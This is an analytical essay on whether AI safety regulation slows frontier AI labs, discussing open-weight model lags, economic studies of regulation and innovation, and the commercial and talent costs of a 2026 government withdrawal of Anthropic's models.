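Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had been about four months behind closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated a lag of about three months, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

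The three-month and four-month estimates use different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show that the gap is closing. Where the worry is hacking, as it was in June, the cybersecurity figure deserves more weight than the others, because a general index can hide a large gap in one dangerous skill.

These lags compare public models, so they leave out models that labs use only internally. They also don't measure catch-up time. The AI Futures Project uses an American lead over China of four to eight months, which is a broader judgment.

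Release rules also distort this measure. If American labs held every new model back for 30 days while Chinese companies released theirs at once, a three-month lag in public models would shrink to two months, even if American research had not slowed. The 90-day review that officials considered would have made the gap disappear from public rankings. Critics could cite those rankings as proof that regulation had lost the race, although the leading labs would still be three months ahead internally.

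A lost lead in public products could still matter commercially, because customers buy what is available and developers build on the models they can use.

### Does regulation slow innovation?

Economists have studied the costs of regulation in other industries for decades. Abiri uses their work to dispute the assumption that safety rules appreciably slow developers, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the "low drag" assumption. Much of the evidence concerns environmental rules. In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push firms to innovate in ways that offset some or all of the cost of complying. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the empirical research in 2017 and found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that the rules could encourage cleaner technologies.

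Abiri goes further, arguing that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", the electric-car makers. That is too strong, since both companies also received large public subsidies. Abiri also observes that investment flows towards regulated markets. But rich countries with large markets attract investment and tend to have more rules, so this doesn't show that the rules helped.

The environmental studies support the narrower conclusion that regulation can redirect innovation towards the problem it targets, at a modest cost to firms. By analogy, AI safety rules might produce better monitoring and testing tools, but that would not show that capability research stays equally fast, which is what matters in a race.

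*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) gives a more direct estimate, using French labour rules that apply once a firm has 50 employees. A firm with 49 has a reason not to grow, and so has less reason to invent something that would make it grow. The economists compared patenting by firms of different sizes and found that the share of innovative firms drops sharply just below the threshold. Firms just below it also increased their patenting less than other firms did when demand for their products rose.

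They then fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns. In the model, the rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.4%. If a rule slowed only the leading AI lab by 5.4%, and nothing else changed, a six-month lead would last about nine years.

The French result gives a useful sense of scale, but its mechanism hardly applies to a frontier lab. Anthropic and OpenAI are far above every threshold in the AI laws and gain nothing by staying small. The study also measures patents, which reflect how much firms invent, not how soon they finish. A rule could leave the number of inventions unchanged while delaying each one by three months. The French result is more relevant to a company approaching California's $500 million threshold, which might hesitate to grow past it.

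In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu, then working with Epoch AI, considered regulation as one of nine objections to their case for explosive economic growth. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, but listed the strength of the regulatory response among their main uncertainties.

When they wrote, governments had little experience of restricting frontier models. Events in June 2026 fit both sides of their assessment. A government showed that it could act by taking a leading company's best models off the market within hours, but it allowed them back in less than three weeks. Three years after that assessment, Cunningham and colleagues still expect that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI, even if the technology could accelerate by itself.

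### Costs beyond compliance

The indirect costs of regulation could be much larger than the direct ones. Lost revenue is the easiest to estimate. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, or about 14% a month. If all of that growth came from new models, and a rule made every model a month late, revenue would be about 12% lower at any given time. That loss would be $2 billion a quarter, or 80 times the $25 million cost of testing. This estimate is an upper limit, because much of the growth presumably came from new customers and heavier use of existing models.

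Losing that revenue would not necessarily slow research. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover such a loss for many years. The loss would immediately affect research at a smaller lab that funds its experiments from recent sales.

Uncertainty can affect investment even when a rule is short-lived. FutureSearch's central forecasts for Anthropic barely changed after the June withdrawal, but the low end of its range for the company's stock-market value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. Its estimated chance of a listing before late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. After the department lifted the controls, the low end recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, earlier than the central forecast.

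These are one forecaster's estimates of what might have happened, not measured losses, but the pattern is plausible. Investors seem to have expected the models to return, while giving more weight to the possibility of a long dispute. FutureSearch thinks some of the damage will last because everyone now knows the government can switch off a company's main product.

The way the government acted probably added to the uncertainty. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Mayer Brown describes the legal theory as novel, since the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to. A statute with a 30-day wait might delay a developer by more days over a year than the June letter did, but the developer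 could plan for it.

Anthropic made a version of this argument. It said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but that applying the June standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, if regulators withdrew every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards, the delays would be far longer than any in the laws described above, because no developer knows how to build a model without such flaws.

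A dispute with the government can also drive customers away. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department of War broke with Anthropic in March and by mid-June said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models. That loss came from a wider political conflict and would not follow from an ordinary safety rule.

Companies sometimes threaten to leave places with strict rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Moving a laboratory would do little to avoid the Act, which applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it trains its models. Withholding a product is more practical. In 2024, Meta decided not to release its multimodal Llama models in the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation,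 but its research continued as before.

Researchers can move abroad too. The June letter cut foreign researchers off from their own employer's newest models, and some might prefer to work in a country where that could not happen. This is speculation, and two weeks is too short to make many people change jobs. But because AI labs recruit from all over the world, a permanent rule of the same kind could harm American research more than all compliance costs combined.

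Smaller developers have the strongest case against direct compliance costs. A $25 million testing programme is about 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 5% of revenue for a company that has just crossed California's $500 million threshold. Most of California's duties don't apply below that threshold. The EU bases its threshold on training compute, so it can cover a company with a large model and hardly any sales. As compute gets cheaper, more such companies will cross the EU threshold unless the Commission raises it.
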